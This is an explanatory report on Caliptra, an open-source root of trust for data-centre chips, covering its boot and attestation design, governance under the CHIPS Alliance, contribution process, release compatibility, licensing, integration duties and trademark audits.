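# Caliptra at the CHIPS Alliance: how an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips is governed, released and checked

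## What Caliptra is and how its code came to the CHIPS Alliance

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips. A root of trust is the part of a chip whose correct behaviour everyone assumes and on which every later security check depends. Caliptra is a small block of circuitry with its own processor, memory and cryptographic engines. A chip maker that builds the block into a larger chip, such as a CPU, a GPU or a solid-state drive controller, is called an integrator. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Caliptra in October 2022. The Open Compute Project (OCP) publishes the specification. OCP is an industry body in which operators of very large data centres develop shared hardware designs with their suppliers. The CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation project for open-source chip design, hosts the code.

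Someone who rents computing power in another company's data centre cannot directly see what software the chips there started with. Caliptra lets a chip report this by signing a statement of which device it is and what code and configuration it started with. A remote party can then check the signature. This is called attestation.

Caliptra's code consists of a circuit design and the firmware that runs on the circuit's processor. The design is written as RTL (register-transfer level) code, from which design tools generate the digital circuit. The firmware starts with the ROM, which nobody can change once the chip leaves the factory. The rest can be replaced and is called mutable firmware. It consists of the first mutable code (FMC), which runs briefly, and the runtime firmware, which answers requests for as long as the chip is on. A mistake in the RTL or the ROM therefore stays in every chip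 already made, but a maker can usually patch a mistake in the mutable firmware.

### One boot, step by step

Such a chip uses both secure boot and measured boot when it starts. *Mjolnir* (2026), a paper on finding vulnerabilities in roots of trust, distinguishes the two. In secure boot, each stage of code verifies a signature on the next stage, which keeps out unsigned code. In measured boot, each stage also computes a hash of the next one, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the code changes, and stores it as a "measurement". This lets an outsider tell which signed code ran, which matters because an old version with a known vulnerability may still have a valid signature.

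The main specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, sets out the order of events. In the original arrangement, passive mode, the surrounding chip keeps its own boot code and Caliptra sits beside it. A normal start goes like this:

1. Power-on logic starts two ROMs, Caliptra's and the host chip's. Caliptra's hardware decrypts a secret unique to that chip, which sits in fuses in scrambled form, derives the chip's identity key from it and immediately erases the secret.
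2. The host chip's ROM waits for a ready signal, then fetches Caliptra's mutable firmware and places it in a mailbox, a piece of memory through which the two sides exchange commands.
3. Caliptra's ROM checks the signatures on that firmware, one from the vendor and one from the chip's owner. It measures the firmware and starts it.
4. The host chip brings up its own firmware in stages. Each stage fetches, authenticates and measures the next, and deposits the measurement in Caliptra before running it.
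5. Caliptra's runtime firmware signs the collected measurements on request.

Some chips have to load code before Caliptra's runtime firmware is running. For these chips, the ROM can hold up to eight measurements. A chip that exceeds the limit must turn attestation off until its next cold reset, because its record would be incomplete.

The signature in the last step carries weight because the signing key itself depends on the firmware. Caliptra follows a standard called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), in which each layer of code combines a secret with a hash of the next layer to make a new secret, the compound device identifier or CDI. In outline:

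- CDI for the FMC = HMAC(device-level CDI; hash of the FMC, security state, owner's key)
- CDI for the runtime = a mix of the FMC's CDI and the hash of the runtime firmware

HMAC is a keyed hash that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Each CDI yields a key pair, and the layer below signs a certificate for the new public key, forming a chain of certificates from the manufacturer to the runtime firmware. Altered runtime firmware gets a different key from the genuine version. It cannot compute the genuine key because the FMC does not pass its own secret to the layer above. The "security state" includes whether the chip's debugging features are unlocked, so a chip in debug mode cannot pass for one in normal operation.

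Step 4 is the weak point because Caliptra signs whatever hashes the host chip's boot code gives it. The CHIPS Alliance specification lists manipulated measurements from the host chip as a possible attack, but leaves the mitigation blank. Version 2.0 reduces the problem by adding a second arrangement, subsystem mode, in which Caliptra is the root of trust for the whole chip. A companion controller, the Manufacturer Control Unit, runs the maker's platform-specific code. Caliptra authorises the controller's firmware and then each further piece of firmware the controller fetches. However, the controller has its own ROM, which starts alongside Caliptra's, and it still has to report any sensitive code it loads early.

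### Why the cloud companies wanted one shared block

Servers had roots of trust before Caliptra, mostly on a separate chip on the motherboard. According to SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, an analyst's account based partly on conversations with engineers at the launch, Microsoft, Google, HPE and Dell all used such a chip, and no standard existed for roots of trust inside processors. An attacker with physical access can bypass a motherboard chip's checks by inserting a device into the wiring between the chip and the processor, but a root of trust inside the processor is much harder to reach.

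As SemiAnalysis understood it, Microsoft and Google wanted different kinds of root of trust in their own chips and in those of their suppliers, and AMD, which had received both requests, tried to bring the two customers together. A shared design lets a supplier build one block instead of a variant for each customer, and lets a cloud company examine one design instead of a proprietary one from each supplier. SemiAnalysis also expected Microsoft and Google to make Caliptra a condition of purchase for compute, networking and storage-controller chips, and that kind of pressure probably does more for adoption than any argument about openness.

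The project's engineers also wanted to keep the block small. Bryan Kelly of Microsoft told SemiAnalysis that security technologies tend to weaken as managers add features inside the protected boundary. Hemaprabhu Jayanna of AMD said Caliptra was "not a landing pad for vendor 'value adds'". The original design therefore handled measurement and identity, and left firmware update and recovery to other parts of the machine. One engineer put its size at well under a square millimetre on a 7-nanometre-class process. The project's slides for Hot Chips (2023), a chip-design conference, compare Caliptra to a door that records entry into a room, however the room is decorated. An auditor who trusts the door has less to inspect. The comparison is fair as far as it goes, but a record of who entered doesn't show what they did inside.

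In public, the founders talked mostly about transparency and consistency. In the Open Compute Project's announcement, Microsoft's Mark Russinovich said low-level hardware security needed more of both. NVIDIA's Paul Chou spoke of standard security protocols across "confidential devices", meaning hardware for confidential computing, which protects a customer's data even from the operator of the machine. Google's Ranganathan (2022), in *Announcing open innovations for a new era of systems design*, pointed to uses that need attestation from the individual chip, and hoped outsiders would help harden the code. At the launch, the sponsors gave these as their reasons for opening the design, but offered no evidence that opening it makes a root of trust harder to break.

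### AI accelerators

The argument for chip-level attestation is fairly strong for AI hardware. The specification gives critical priority to devices that handle unencrypted user data, and an accelerator running a customer's model will usually hold both the model's weights and the customer's inputs unencrypted while it computes. An attestation report from the CPU next to it doesn't cover the accelerator. The project's charter accordingly names GPUs and TPUs (Google's AI chips) among its targets, along with CPUs and data-processing units.

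Accelerators did not need Caliptra for attestation. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), NVIDIA's H100 has its own root of trust, with secure boot, signed reports and keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip. A shared block adds a design that people outside the vendor can read and a common way of reporting across vendors. Interest in common reporting has grown as AI services spread beyond the largest data centres. In its preview of OCP's October 2026 summit, the CHIPS Alliance (2026) listed a panel on running AI models at regional and telecom sites under separate owners, with Caliptra as one of the proposed sources of trust between them.

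Researchers who study how governments might verify compliance with AI rules have also taken an interest in Caliptra. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that could verify claims about the chip's use or enforce limits on it. They name Caliptra and OpenTitan, an earlier open-source root of trust, as designs that engineers could extend into such a processor. This would be a large extension, because Caliptra's attestation identifies a device and the firmware it started, but does not reveal whether the chip is training or serving a model, which model it is, or what anybody uses it for. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list getting from verified system software to a verified AI workload as an open research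 problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* likewise rates workload attestation on accelerators as needing more research before regulators could rely on it.

### From the 2022 launch to a graduated project

The CHIPS Alliance was about three and a half years old when Caliptra appeared. The Linux Foundation (2019) announced the alliance on 11 March 2019 as a place to host and curate open-source code for chip design. Its early backers included Esperanto Technologies, Google, SiFive and Western Digital. Western Digital planned to contribute a processor core named SweRV. Caliptra's processor belongs to the same family, now called VeeR, which was at the alliance before Caliptra.

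The partners launched Caliptra at the Open Compute Project (OCP) summit in San Jose in October 2022. OCP released version 0.5 of the specification for comment, and in the same announcement Mark Papermaster, AMD's chief technology officer, described the 0.5 RTL as available through the CHIPS Alliance. But Ranganathan, writing on 18 October, promised initial code "in the coming months". On Microsoft's Azure blog, Russinovich and Kelly also put the release of the RTL and firmware in the future, and added that collaboration on both would run under the CHIPS Alliance. It is clear from the launch statements that the code was intended for the CHIPS Alliance, but the exact day on which outsiders could first download it is unclear.

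On 19 October 2022, OCP and the Linux Foundation announced a framework for joint projects, with Caliptra as its new example. AIwire's *Open Compute Project Foundation Expands Collaboration with the Linux Foundation* (2022) reproduces the release. George Tchaparian, OCP's chief executive, said the Linux Foundation's strength was collaborative software development and OCP's was hardware specifications and supply chains. The two had begun working this way that April on software for network switches. Caliptra fits this division a little awkwardly, since most of its value is in the hardware. But RTL is text that engineers edit, review and test much as they do software, and for practical purposes it went to the software side.

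On 13 December 2022, the CHIPS Alliance (2022) announced that Caliptra had joined, and that the alliance would oversee the RTL, the verification suite (the tests that check the circuit design) and the firmware, while OCP kept the hardware specification. Google and AMD were already members. Microsoft now joined at the Platinum level and NVIDIA at the Silver level.

All this happened early in the code's development, when the specification was at version 0.5. SemiAnalysis reported that Google and Microsoft were aiming to have Caliptra in their own chips in 2024. The founders divided the work between OCP and the CHIPS Alliance before there was a finished product, and most of the development then took place at the alliance. OCP publishes the major revisions of the specification, but the alliance keeps the evolving documentation with the code, according to the front page of its *Caliptra* repository.

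On 4 May 2023, the alliance's Technical Steering Committee adopted a charter for a Caliptra workgroup (CHIPS Alliance, 2023). The charter defines the scope as the circuit design and firmware of an integrated root of trust, and gives Caliptra its own committee, with its own voting rules.

In 2025 the workgroup reached "graduated" status. Rob Mains, then head of the alliance, wrote in his review of the year, *CHIPS Alliance 2025* (Mains, 2026), that graduation makes a project an official project of the Linux Foundation and the CHIPS Alliance. He also reported widespread adoption of Caliptra in chips for cloud computing, memory and storage, but didn't name a product. Graduation reflects a project's standing within the organisation rather than an assessment of its code. OpenPRoT, a firmware project, also graduated in 2025, although the alliance's board still placed it in its architecture phase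 in CHIPS Alliance's *Our Vision and Priorities for 2026*. Mains was due to retire at the end of March 2026, and the board chose to go without a general manager that year. This left the alliance to its governing board and a Technical Advisory Council, with support from Linux Foundation project managers.

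## Who decides, and how a change gets into the code

Caliptra's own Technical Advisory Committee (the Caliptra committee) reviews Caliptra's code and decides what goes into the root of trust. The CHIPS Alliance's governing board and Technical Advisory Council do not review the code. The committee and the council are both abbreviated to TAC, so "TAC" in minutes or slides can refer to either. Under the alliance's rules, the council can accept, graduate or archive a project, and each Platinum member and each graduated project has one vote.

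### The committee and its charter

Under the CHIPS Alliance charter of May 2023, the committee has three classes of member. RTL maintainers oversee the circuit design, and firmware maintainers oversee the ROM and the mutable firmware. Voting members cast the committee's votes, including those on membership and the Caliptra trademark. Members of all three classes can merge changes.

A company that has joined the alliance and signed its agreements may nominate employees to the committee. Once the committee accepts a nominee, the company should keep one employee in each class, and it can replace them at any time. Each company therefore has one vote, however many engineers it assigns. Votes also don't depend on membership tier, so NVIDIA's vote on Caliptra counts the same as Microsoft's, even though NVIDIA joined the alliance at a lower level.

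Other contributors are "Volunteer Developers", even if an employer pays them for the work. They can propose changes, comment on others' changes and attend meetings, but they cannot vote or merge. A volunteer can join the committee if two-thirds of the voting members approve. The members may consider only the technical quality of the volunteer's contributions, but they choose how to measure it. The charter sets no comparable test for a company's nominee.

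The committee must hold its technical discussions in public, on GitHub, open mailing lists or calls that anyone may join. That makes Caliptra more open than some comparable projects, such as OpenTitan, whose technical committee keeps its minutes confidential. The workgroup meets every Thursday at 1pm Pacific time, and the CHIPS Alliance lists Bharat Pillilli as its leader.

The voting members can amend the charter by a vote at a meeting, with a week's notice and minutes showing how each of them voted. The alliance's board can veto an amendment that departs unacceptably from the alliance's purpose or unreasonably increases risk for participants. The veto is an outside check because Caliptra's founders are a minority on the board. The CHIPS Alliance's *Governance* page lists nine board members, of whom three work for founders (Microsoft, Google and AMD). The veto applies only to the charter,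 not to decisions about code, and the board's meetings are private unless it chooses otherwise.

### Counting votes among four companies

The charter requires a two-thirds vote of the voting members, with two-thirds of them participating, to admit a volunteer, remove a member or amend the charter. It is unclear whether the first two-thirds means all voting members or only those participating. The CHIPS Alliance gives a different figure in its 2025 project slides, a three-quarters vote on "major technical issues", and names the four founding companies as the whole committee. With four voters, the rules work out as follows:

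| Rule | Yes votes needed if all four vote | Yes votes needed if three vote |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of all voting members | 3 | 3 |
| Two-thirds of those taking part | 3 | 2 |
| Three-quarters, on either count | 3 | 3 |

The second row is probably the right reading of the charter, because a separate rule on turnout would add nothing if two-thirds of all members had to vote yes. Under that reading, the charter allows two companies to amend it over a third's objection if the fourth misses the meeting, though the week's notice and the board's veto make this unlikely.

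The three-quarters figure doesn't necessarily contradict the charter, which sets no threshold for technical decisions. It may be the committee's working rule for technical disputes, or a loose way of saying "three of the four". In practice, when all four companies vote, a decision needs three votes, so any two can block it. A major change can therefore be stopped by Google and Microsoft, the big cloud buyers, or by AMD and NVIDIA, which sell them chips.

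The CHIPS Alliance (2025) still named the same four companies as the Caliptra partners when it announced version 2.1 of the RTL in October 2025. Readers can check who holds a vote today in the committee's member list, which is among the governance documents on the CHIPS Alliance's *Additional Resources* page.

### From proposal to merged code

Contributors must first sign the contributor licence agreement, which licenses their work to the project. Signing is free and does not oblige them to contribute further. According to the CHIPS Alliance, even members must sign, because the agreement is separate from membership. Anyone contributing as part of their job should check whether their employer has already signed.

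On Caliptra's front page, the CHIPS Alliance asks people to sign before they join the mailing list or chat channel. But under the CHIPS Alliance contributing guide, the only way to sign is to submit a pull request (a proposed change to the code). An automated tool then checks for a signature and, if it finds none, supplies a link to the signing page. Newcomers may therefore have to submit a small correction before they can join the discussion.

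The next steps for an outside contributor depend on the size of the change, according to *Caliptra Contributing Process*, by Caleb Whitehead, a hardware engineer at Microsoft, and Tim Trippel, a software engineer at Google. For a small change, the contributor sends a pull request, and may file an issue (a public note on GitHub describing the problem) beforehand. For a large change, the contributor must first get the committee's approval for a written proposal, called a request for comments (RFC).

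"Large" changes include new hardware components, changes to the boot process or to the commands and registers that the rest of the chip uses to communicate with Caliptra, and anything that alters Caliptra's security. The number of lines matters little. Switching to a new version of a development tool also counts, because every other developer then has to switch too.

One of Whitehead and Trippel's examples of a large change is moving VeeR, Caliptra's processor core, from 32 to 64 bits. They don't work the example through, but their rules show roughly what it would take. The proposer would open an issue in the relevant Caliptra repository with "[RFC]" at the start of its title, and fill in these fields:

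- Scope, meaning the parts of the project the change affects. A 64-bit core would change the RTL, but engineers would also have to rebuild and retest the ROM and the mutable firmware, which they wrote for a 32-bit processor.
- Rationale. Here the proposer would have to explain why a block whose designers wanted it small needs a wider processor.
- Implementation, with the alternatives, their trade-offs and an estimate of the time needed. Widening VeeR is one option and adopting another core is a second.
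- Test plan, for both the hardware and the firmware.
- Maintenance, which means naming a person or team to be the point of contact for the feature, now and in the future.

The maintenance field is likely to be the hardest for an outsider to fill in. A company can name a team and replace people who leave, whereas a graduate student who has designed a better core may be unable to promise five years of support. It is still reasonable to ask for this, because chips with the new core would stay in data centres long after its author had moved on.

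The committee reviews proposals every two weeks, and a delegate sends its response to the proposer. The proposer may start writing code in the meantime and use it to support the proposal, but the committee won't merge any of it before approving the RFC.

After approval, the proposer works in a separate copy of the repository and submits the code in pull requests of fewer than 500 lines. Reviewers can examine the first ones while the proposer is still writing the rest. Small pull requests are easier to read closely, but reviewers can miss flaws that arise only when the pieces interact. The RFC review and the tests on the whole design have to catch those.

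The consortium decides whether to accept a change. Whitehead and Trippel use that term for what are in effect the companies behind the project. The consortium's engineers review each pull request and, for hardware, work through a checklist. They add the new tests to the standing test suite and make sure the suite passes in simulation and on an FPGA (a chip that engineers can configure to behave like the design). They run proprietary tools and audit the reports, for example on how much of the design the tests exercised. They also check the documentation and sign off security-critical changes.

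An outsider can do much of this work in advance, but not all of it. The proprietary tools are the clearest obstacle, because a contributor without a licence for them can't reproduce the run and has to rely on someone inside the consortium to do it and explain any failure. An outsider also can't give the security sign-off, for which Whitehead and Trippel list no criteria. They set no deadline for a decision and describe no appeal against a refusal. One of their stated aims is to limit the consortium representatives' work in reviewing proposals, which is understandable but moves much of the burden onto the contributor.

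A contributor whose change the committee rejects can still use it. The code is under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone may modify it and build the result into a chip. But the contributor would have to maintain their own version and might lose the right to call it Caliptra.

### Who does the work and who pays

The Linux Foundation's *CHIPS Alliance Fund* page listed 555 contributors to Caliptra from 36 organisations in January 2026. By April, the Linux Foundation's count had risen to 571 contributors from 39 organisations. The Linux Foundation defines an active contributor as someone who made a commit (a recorded change to the code), opened an issue or sent a pull request in the chosen period, so a person who once reported a bug counts as much as a full-time engineer. It also infers people's employers from public profiles, email domains and other signals, and warns that the results are sometimes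 wrong.

Comparing projects on the same page is more informative, since their figures share these faults. In April, Caliptra had about 15 contributors per organisation. VeeR had about 8 (520 people from 67 organisations), and Chisel, a hardware design language that the alliance also hosts, had about 4 (623 from 157). Caliptra's contributors seem to be concentrated in fewer organisations, which is expected when a few large companies run a project. The totals don't show what share of the code the four founders wrote.

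Other firms also take part. Antmicro, an engineering company with a seat on the alliance's board, has worked on automated testing for Caliptra's processor core, as described in the CHIPS Alliance's *Open source and CI-driven RTL testing and verification for Caliptra’s RISC-V VeeR*. The alliance's preview of the October 2026 OCP summit listed speakers from Intel, Marvell and the four founders for its Caliptra and VeeR sessions. Mains named Microchip, Cisco, Synopsys and Rambus among the organisations that joined the alliance in 2025, but membership is weaker evidence of taking part in Caliptra because members don't have to contribute to any project.

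The alliance's fees are low by the standards of the chip industry. The Linux Foundation's *The CHIPS Alliance Fund Directed Fund Participation Agreement* (2022) set them at $30,000 a year for Platinum members, $12,500 for Gold and $5,000 for Silver. A member must also belong to the Linux Foundation, which cost a company with 5,000 or more employees at least another $20,000. Such a company could become eligible for the Caliptra committee as a Silver member for about $25,000 a year. To get a vote, it would also need the existing voters to accept its nominee, which is harder than paying the fees.

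The CHIPS Alliance board raised membership dues by 25% for 2026, telling members in a letter that it wanted to build reserves for future changes of leadership and concentrate spending on technical infrastructure and programme management. If the 2022 fees were still in force before the rise, a Platinum member now pays $37,500. The 2022 agreement caps Platinum membership at 15 unless the board votes to raise the limit, and 15 members would pay roughly $560,000 a year in total. That would pay for only a handful of chip engineers, and the alliance has other projects to support, so most of the cost of developing Caliptra must fall on the companies that lend it their staff.

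Caliptra also has a separate source of money, the Caliptra Supplemental Fund. Mains listed it among the milestones of 2025 as "facilitating joint investment", but did not give an amount or name the investors. Without those details, it's hard to say whether the fund gives anyone outside the founding companies more influence.

Mains expected the alliance to find a successor, and Matt Cockrell, the board's chair, to lead it until then. The board instead planned to leave Mains's post empty for the year. Cockrell works for Google, and so does Aaron Cunningham, the council's chair, according to the council's member list. Neither position as chair carries a vote on Caliptra's code. But the alliance has lost a full-time head who worked for the Linux Foundation, and employees of Google, one of the founders, now chair its two main bodies.

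### The argument over founder control

Tight control makes sense for a root of trust because everyone who relies on Caliptra has to trust whatever the committee merges, including code that nobody can patch later. It also keeps the block consistent. If each supplier could add its own commands, the cloud companies would soon be back to separate variants. In the CHIPS Alliance's *Developer Spotlight* (2025), Mains argued that large collaborations between companies depend on trust and on shared technical and business aims. Four companies can agree on such aims more easily than a much larger group could.

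The four also compete with other companies that might want to use the block. A rival chip maker that finds a problem shortly before its design goes to the factory can publish a fix, but it needs its competitors to merge the fix into the shared version, and they have no deadline. Joining the alliance is a limited remedy. Qualcomm joined as a Platinum member in July 2026, and its representative, Lu Dai, joined the board (Cockrell, 2026, *Qualcomm Joins CHIPS Alliance as Platinum Member*). Qualcomm can now vote on whether to veto an amendment to Caliptra's charter, but the board seat gives it no vote on Caliptra's design. The alliance's funding charter forbids the board to exclude members from the alliance on unreasonable or discriminatory grounds, but the Caliptra charter has no matching rule for companies that want a seat on the committee.

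The need for consistency justifies strict reviewers. It is a weaker reason to keep the votes with the founders, because the charter already has maintainers oversee the code and voting members decide who belongs to the committee. Admitting a fifth company would not oblige anyone to accept worse code, and would shift the balance of votes only modestly. If all five voted, both the two-thirds and the three-quarters rule would require four yes votes. The four founders could still pass anything they agreed on, but three of them could no longer overrule the fourth without the newcomer's support.

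## Choosing a release, building it into a chip and using the Caliptra name

A company can build Caliptra into a chip without a vote on the committee or anyone's permission. It has to choose versions that work together and supply the parts the project leaves out. To sell the result under the Caliptra name, it also has to complete an audit.

### The specification and the code

OCP published revision 1.0 of the specification in March 2024 and revision 2.0 in July 2025, according to the revision table in CHIPS Alliance (2025). The alliance's working documents change more often. Specification revision numbers and code release numbers look alike but don't match one to one. The documentation for code release 1.2 still carries specification revision 1.0. The working specification for 2.1 is labelled "Version 0.1" and contains a reminder to add links to other documents that were still drafts.

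The code also tends to come out before OCP's matching revision. In the CHIPS Alliance slides from 2025, code release 1.0 is dated February 2024, one month before the OCP revision, and 2.0 is dated April 2025, three months before.

An integrator may therefore find that the OCP text and the code disagree. The specification's introduction explains who publishes what, but gives no rule for settling a conflict. The code of the chosen release is probably the better guide to what the chip will do, because the factory will make the circuit from the RTL, not the specification. But the mistake may be in the code, so the integrator should raise the difference with the project before sending the design to the factory.

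### Two licences

The code is under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone can copy, modify and distribute it, including in commercial products. Each contributor also grants a licence to any of their patents that their contribution would infringe. A user who sues, claiming that the code infringes a patent, loses that patent licence. Users must keep the legal notices, but they don't have to publish their changes. The licence gives no general right to use the project's trademarks.

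The specification is licensed under a modified version of the Open Web Foundation Agreement 0.9, a standard contract for technical specifications. Signatories to the unmodified agreement let others copy and build on the text, and promise not to assert patents that any implementation would necessarily infringe. OCP's modified version dates from October 2024, and an integrator's lawyers should read it because the changes could affect the patent terms.

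CHIPS Alliance lists AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia as the companies that contributed to the specification under this agreement. Google, a founder, is not on the list. The licence notice warns that companies outside the agreement may hold relevant rights, and OCP accepts no responsibility for identifying them.

This matters most to a company that wants to write its own version from the specification. It would have patent promises from three founders but, on this list, none from Google. A company that uses the published code also gets Google's Apache patent licence for whatever Google contributed to it. Google's absence from the list doesn't show that it refused to sign, and OCP will supply copies of the signed agreements on request.

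### Which repository does what

The code is spread over several repositories. An integrator will mostly deal with these:

| Job | Repository |
|---|---|
| Circuit design of the core | caliptra-rtl |
| Circuit design of the subsystem, including the Manufacturer Control Unit | caliptra-ss |
| Caliptra's ROM and mutable firmware | caliptra-sw |
| Firmware and development kit for the control unit | caliptra-mcu-sw |
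| Post-quantum accelerator | adams-bridge |
| VeeR processor core | Cores-VeeR-EL2 |

Adams Bridge is a circuit that speeds up ML-DSA and ML-KEM, two algorithms that the US standards agency NIST chose for their resistance to attacks by quantum computers. ML-DSA makes signatures, and ML-KEM lets two parties establish a shared key. For a chip in passive mode, the integrator works mainly with the core's RTL and firmware. In subsystem mode, the integrator also works with the repositories for the subsystem and the control unit.

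### What each version added

The main changes, from CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* and the 2025 slides, are:

| Version | Main additions |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | Identity, measurement and attestation |
| 1.1 | Faster elliptic-curve cryptography, hardware support for LMS (a quantum-resistant signature scheme) and new firmware commands |
| 1.2 | Commands that check other firmware against a signed list, and later retrieval of the request for the chip's identity certificate |
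| 2.0 | Subsystem mode, ML-DSA signatures on Caliptra's firmware, recovery under an OCP standard and cryptographic services for the rest of the chip |
| 2.1 | ML-KEM and OCP L.O.C.K., which manages keys for self-encrypting drives |

Microsoft developed L.O.C.K. with Google and the storage makers Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm. According to the CHIPS Alliance, L.O.C.K. isolates the drive's keys in hardware and lets the drive attest that it has securely erased its data. A network chip maker gains little from this feature but may still want 2.1 for ML-KEM.

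In subsystem mode, version 2.1 cuts the core's mailbox to 16 KiB, so a team moving from 2.0 should check whether any of its software sends larger messages.

Version 2.2 was not yet on the release page in May 2026. In August, the CHIPS Alliance previewed talks on the new version's features. The subsystem will be able to receive its boot firmware over USB 2.0, then hand control of the USB connection to a microcontroller elsewhere in the chip. Google, Microsoft and lowRISC, a non-profit chip-engineering company, have also extended the tests for 2.2. The preview included no release date, so a team with a fixed factory deadline would be safer planning around 2.1.

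### Matching the parts

The project numbers the RTL, the ROM and the two layers of mutable firmware separately, in the form major.minor.patch. The first two numbers identify a set of features, and the third rises with each round of bug fixes. The release page lists which combinations work together:

| RTL | ROM | Mutable firmware |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0.x | 1.0.x | 1.0.x, 1.1.x or 1.2.x |
| 1.1.x | 1.1.x | 1.1.x or 1.2.x |
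| 1.1.x | 1.2.x | 1.2.x |
| 2.0.2 or later | 2.0.x | 2.0.x |
| 2.1.x | 2.1.x | 2.1.x |

If a chip left the factory with 1.0 RTL and 1.0 ROM, its maker can install 1.2 firmware and gain the commands that check other firmware against a signed list. But no update can give the chip the faster cryptography of 1.1, which needs 1.1 RTL, or the later retrieval of the certificate request, which needs 1.2 ROM.

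Suppose the maker plans a new production run and wants to keep the old circuit but replace the ROM. The table lists no combination of 1.0 RTL with a later ROM, so the maker would have to move to 1.1 RTL to use the 1.2 ROM.

The rules are tighter for version 2. The 2.0 ROM needs RTL 2.0.2 or later, so a team that built its chip from RTL 2.0.0 or 2.0.1 would have no supported ROM. The table also lists no combination of 2.1 firmware with 2.0 hardware, so owners of 2.0 chips should expect fixes from the 2.0 line and shouldn't count on new features from 2.1 firmware.

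### Patches and security version numbers

The project keeps older versions in separate branches so a chipmaker can take a bug fix without taking new features. RTL fixes for version 1.1, for example, go into a branch named patch_v1.1. The 1.0 and 1.1 firmware share one branch, caliptra-1.x.

According to the release page in May 2026, the "main" branch held version 2.1 of Caliptra's own firmware but version 2.0 of the control unit's firmware. The control unit's 2.1 firmware was in "main-2.1". A team that downloaded "main" from both repositories would therefore get mismatched versions. Starting from the tagged releases, which mark fixed points in each branch, avoids this problem.

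Mutable firmware also has a security version number, which the project raises when a security-critical fix requires it. The chip can reject firmware whose number is below a minimum stored in its fuses, to stop an attacker from reinstalling an old, vulnerable version. The FMC and the runtime firmware have separate numbers.

Every release on the page has the numbers 0/0. A chip can't use these numbers alone to distinguish an early release from a later one with more bug fixes. A cloud company that wants to exclude a particular old release therefore has to check the measurement in the attestation report.

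### What the integrator has to supply

The RTL describes what the circuit should do, but a factory needs a physical layout for a particular manufacturing process. The specification leaves the layout to the integrator, along with analogue parts, physical protections, certification and testing after manufacture. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Integration Specification* gives the details for version 2.0.

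The integrator connects memory blocks for the processor, the mailbox and Adams Bridge. It also replaces some generic modules with versions for its own manufacturing process. The project validated the design at 400 MHz and leaves any other clock speed to the integrator.

Caliptra needs unpredictable numbers for its cryptography. In passive mode, the chip can send raw electronic noise to Caliptra's own random number generator or supply finished random numbers from elsewhere. Subsystem mode requires Caliptra's own generator. On a fairly modern manufacturing process, the noise source should deliver more than 400,000 samples a second.

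**Manufacturing secrets.** A 256-bit obfuscation key unscrambles the unique secret in each chip's fuses at power-on. The integrator chooses this key, ideally just before the design goes to the factory, and must keep it secret. Anyone with both the key and the contents of a chip's fuses could work out the chip's identity and impersonate it. The alternative is a circuit that uses tiny manufacturing variations to produce a different key in each chip, so no one has to know the key.

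A second key, 512 bits long, protects the request for the chip's identity certificate. The factory can use this key to check that the request came from a genuine Caliptra block before the maker's certificate authority signs the request.

**Physical protection.** An attacker who has the chip in hand can briefly disturb its power supply to make it skip a check, or measure its power use to infer a key. The specification strongly recommends countermeasures, but the integrator decides the physical design, so chips with identical Caliptra code can differ a good deal in how well they resist such attacks.

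**Certification.** The 2025 slides describe Caliptra as "FIPS 140-3 Ready", referring to the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. A chipmaker still has to obtain any certificate for its own product.

### Why the project wants the code left alone

The Apache licence allows changes, but the specification calls for integrators to adopt the RTL and firmware "as-is, without modification". The main reason is consistency, since private changes would undo the benefit of examining one shared design. A maker that changes the design also has to adapt every later security fix to its own version.

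The request also covers Caliptra's spare connections, 64 general-purpose input wires and 64 output wires for features that the project may define late. The CHIPS Alliance warns integrators not to invent their own uses for these wires, because this could make the chip less secure than the consortium intended.

This seems to conflict with the 2025 slides, which describe Caliptra as "extensible and customizable by integrators". The subsystem mostly resolves the conflict, because makers can put their own features in the control unit's firmware and leave Caliptra's core untouched. The project supplies a development kit for that firmware. In passive mode, makers can put such features in the rest of the chip.

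### Using the name

Products that adopt Caliptra must complete a trademark audit before their makers can claim to use it, according to Keysight's *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness*. Keysight is a testing company with an interest in selling such audits, but the alliance's own index of governance documents also lists a trademark usage policy, an audit process and brand guidelines. Under the charter, the Caliptra committee sets the technical criteria for using the name.

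In outline, a maker would:

1. Read the usage policy and audit process, and ask the committee which requirements apply to its version.
2. Collect evidence for each item in the project's *Caliptra Checklist and Evaluation Methodology*.
3. Hire a laboratory that performs the audit. Tetrel's *Open Compute Project* offers it as a service to device makers.
4. Fix what the laboratory finds and complete the audit.
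5. Use the name as the brand guidelines allow.

Thales' *Strengthening the Fundamental Security Pillars for Caliptra*, a sales brief from July 2026, repeats some of the checklist. The maker must generate each chip's secret with a cryptographically secure random number generator, seeded from a source that meets a NIST standard. The identity certificates, including those of the maker's certificate authority, must follow set formats and use approved algorithms and key sizes. Nobody can check these points by reading the public code, because they depend on what happens in the maker's factory, which is a good reason to audit each product as well as the shared design.

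Keysight adds that many makers combine the trademark audit with a review under OCP S.A.F.E. Tetrel notes that S.A.F.E. has no pass mark beyond completing the review, so a S.A.F.E. report alone doesn't show that a product may use the Caliptra name.

The 2025 slides give the committee control over licensing the Caliptra trademark, but the laboratories don't explain whether it approves each product or automatically accepts a completed audit. A chip maker that competes with the founders would benefit from finding out which before paying for an audit. A maker can avoid the question by using the code without the name, but a customer that requires Caliptra may not accept the chip.

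### Which products use it

The specification calls Caliptra a "committed intercept" for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and for AMD's server chips, meaning the companies have committed to including it in future designs. This is stronger than general support for the project, but it doesn't identify a chip that a customer can buy or examine. The specification doesn't list a similar commitment from NVIDIA.

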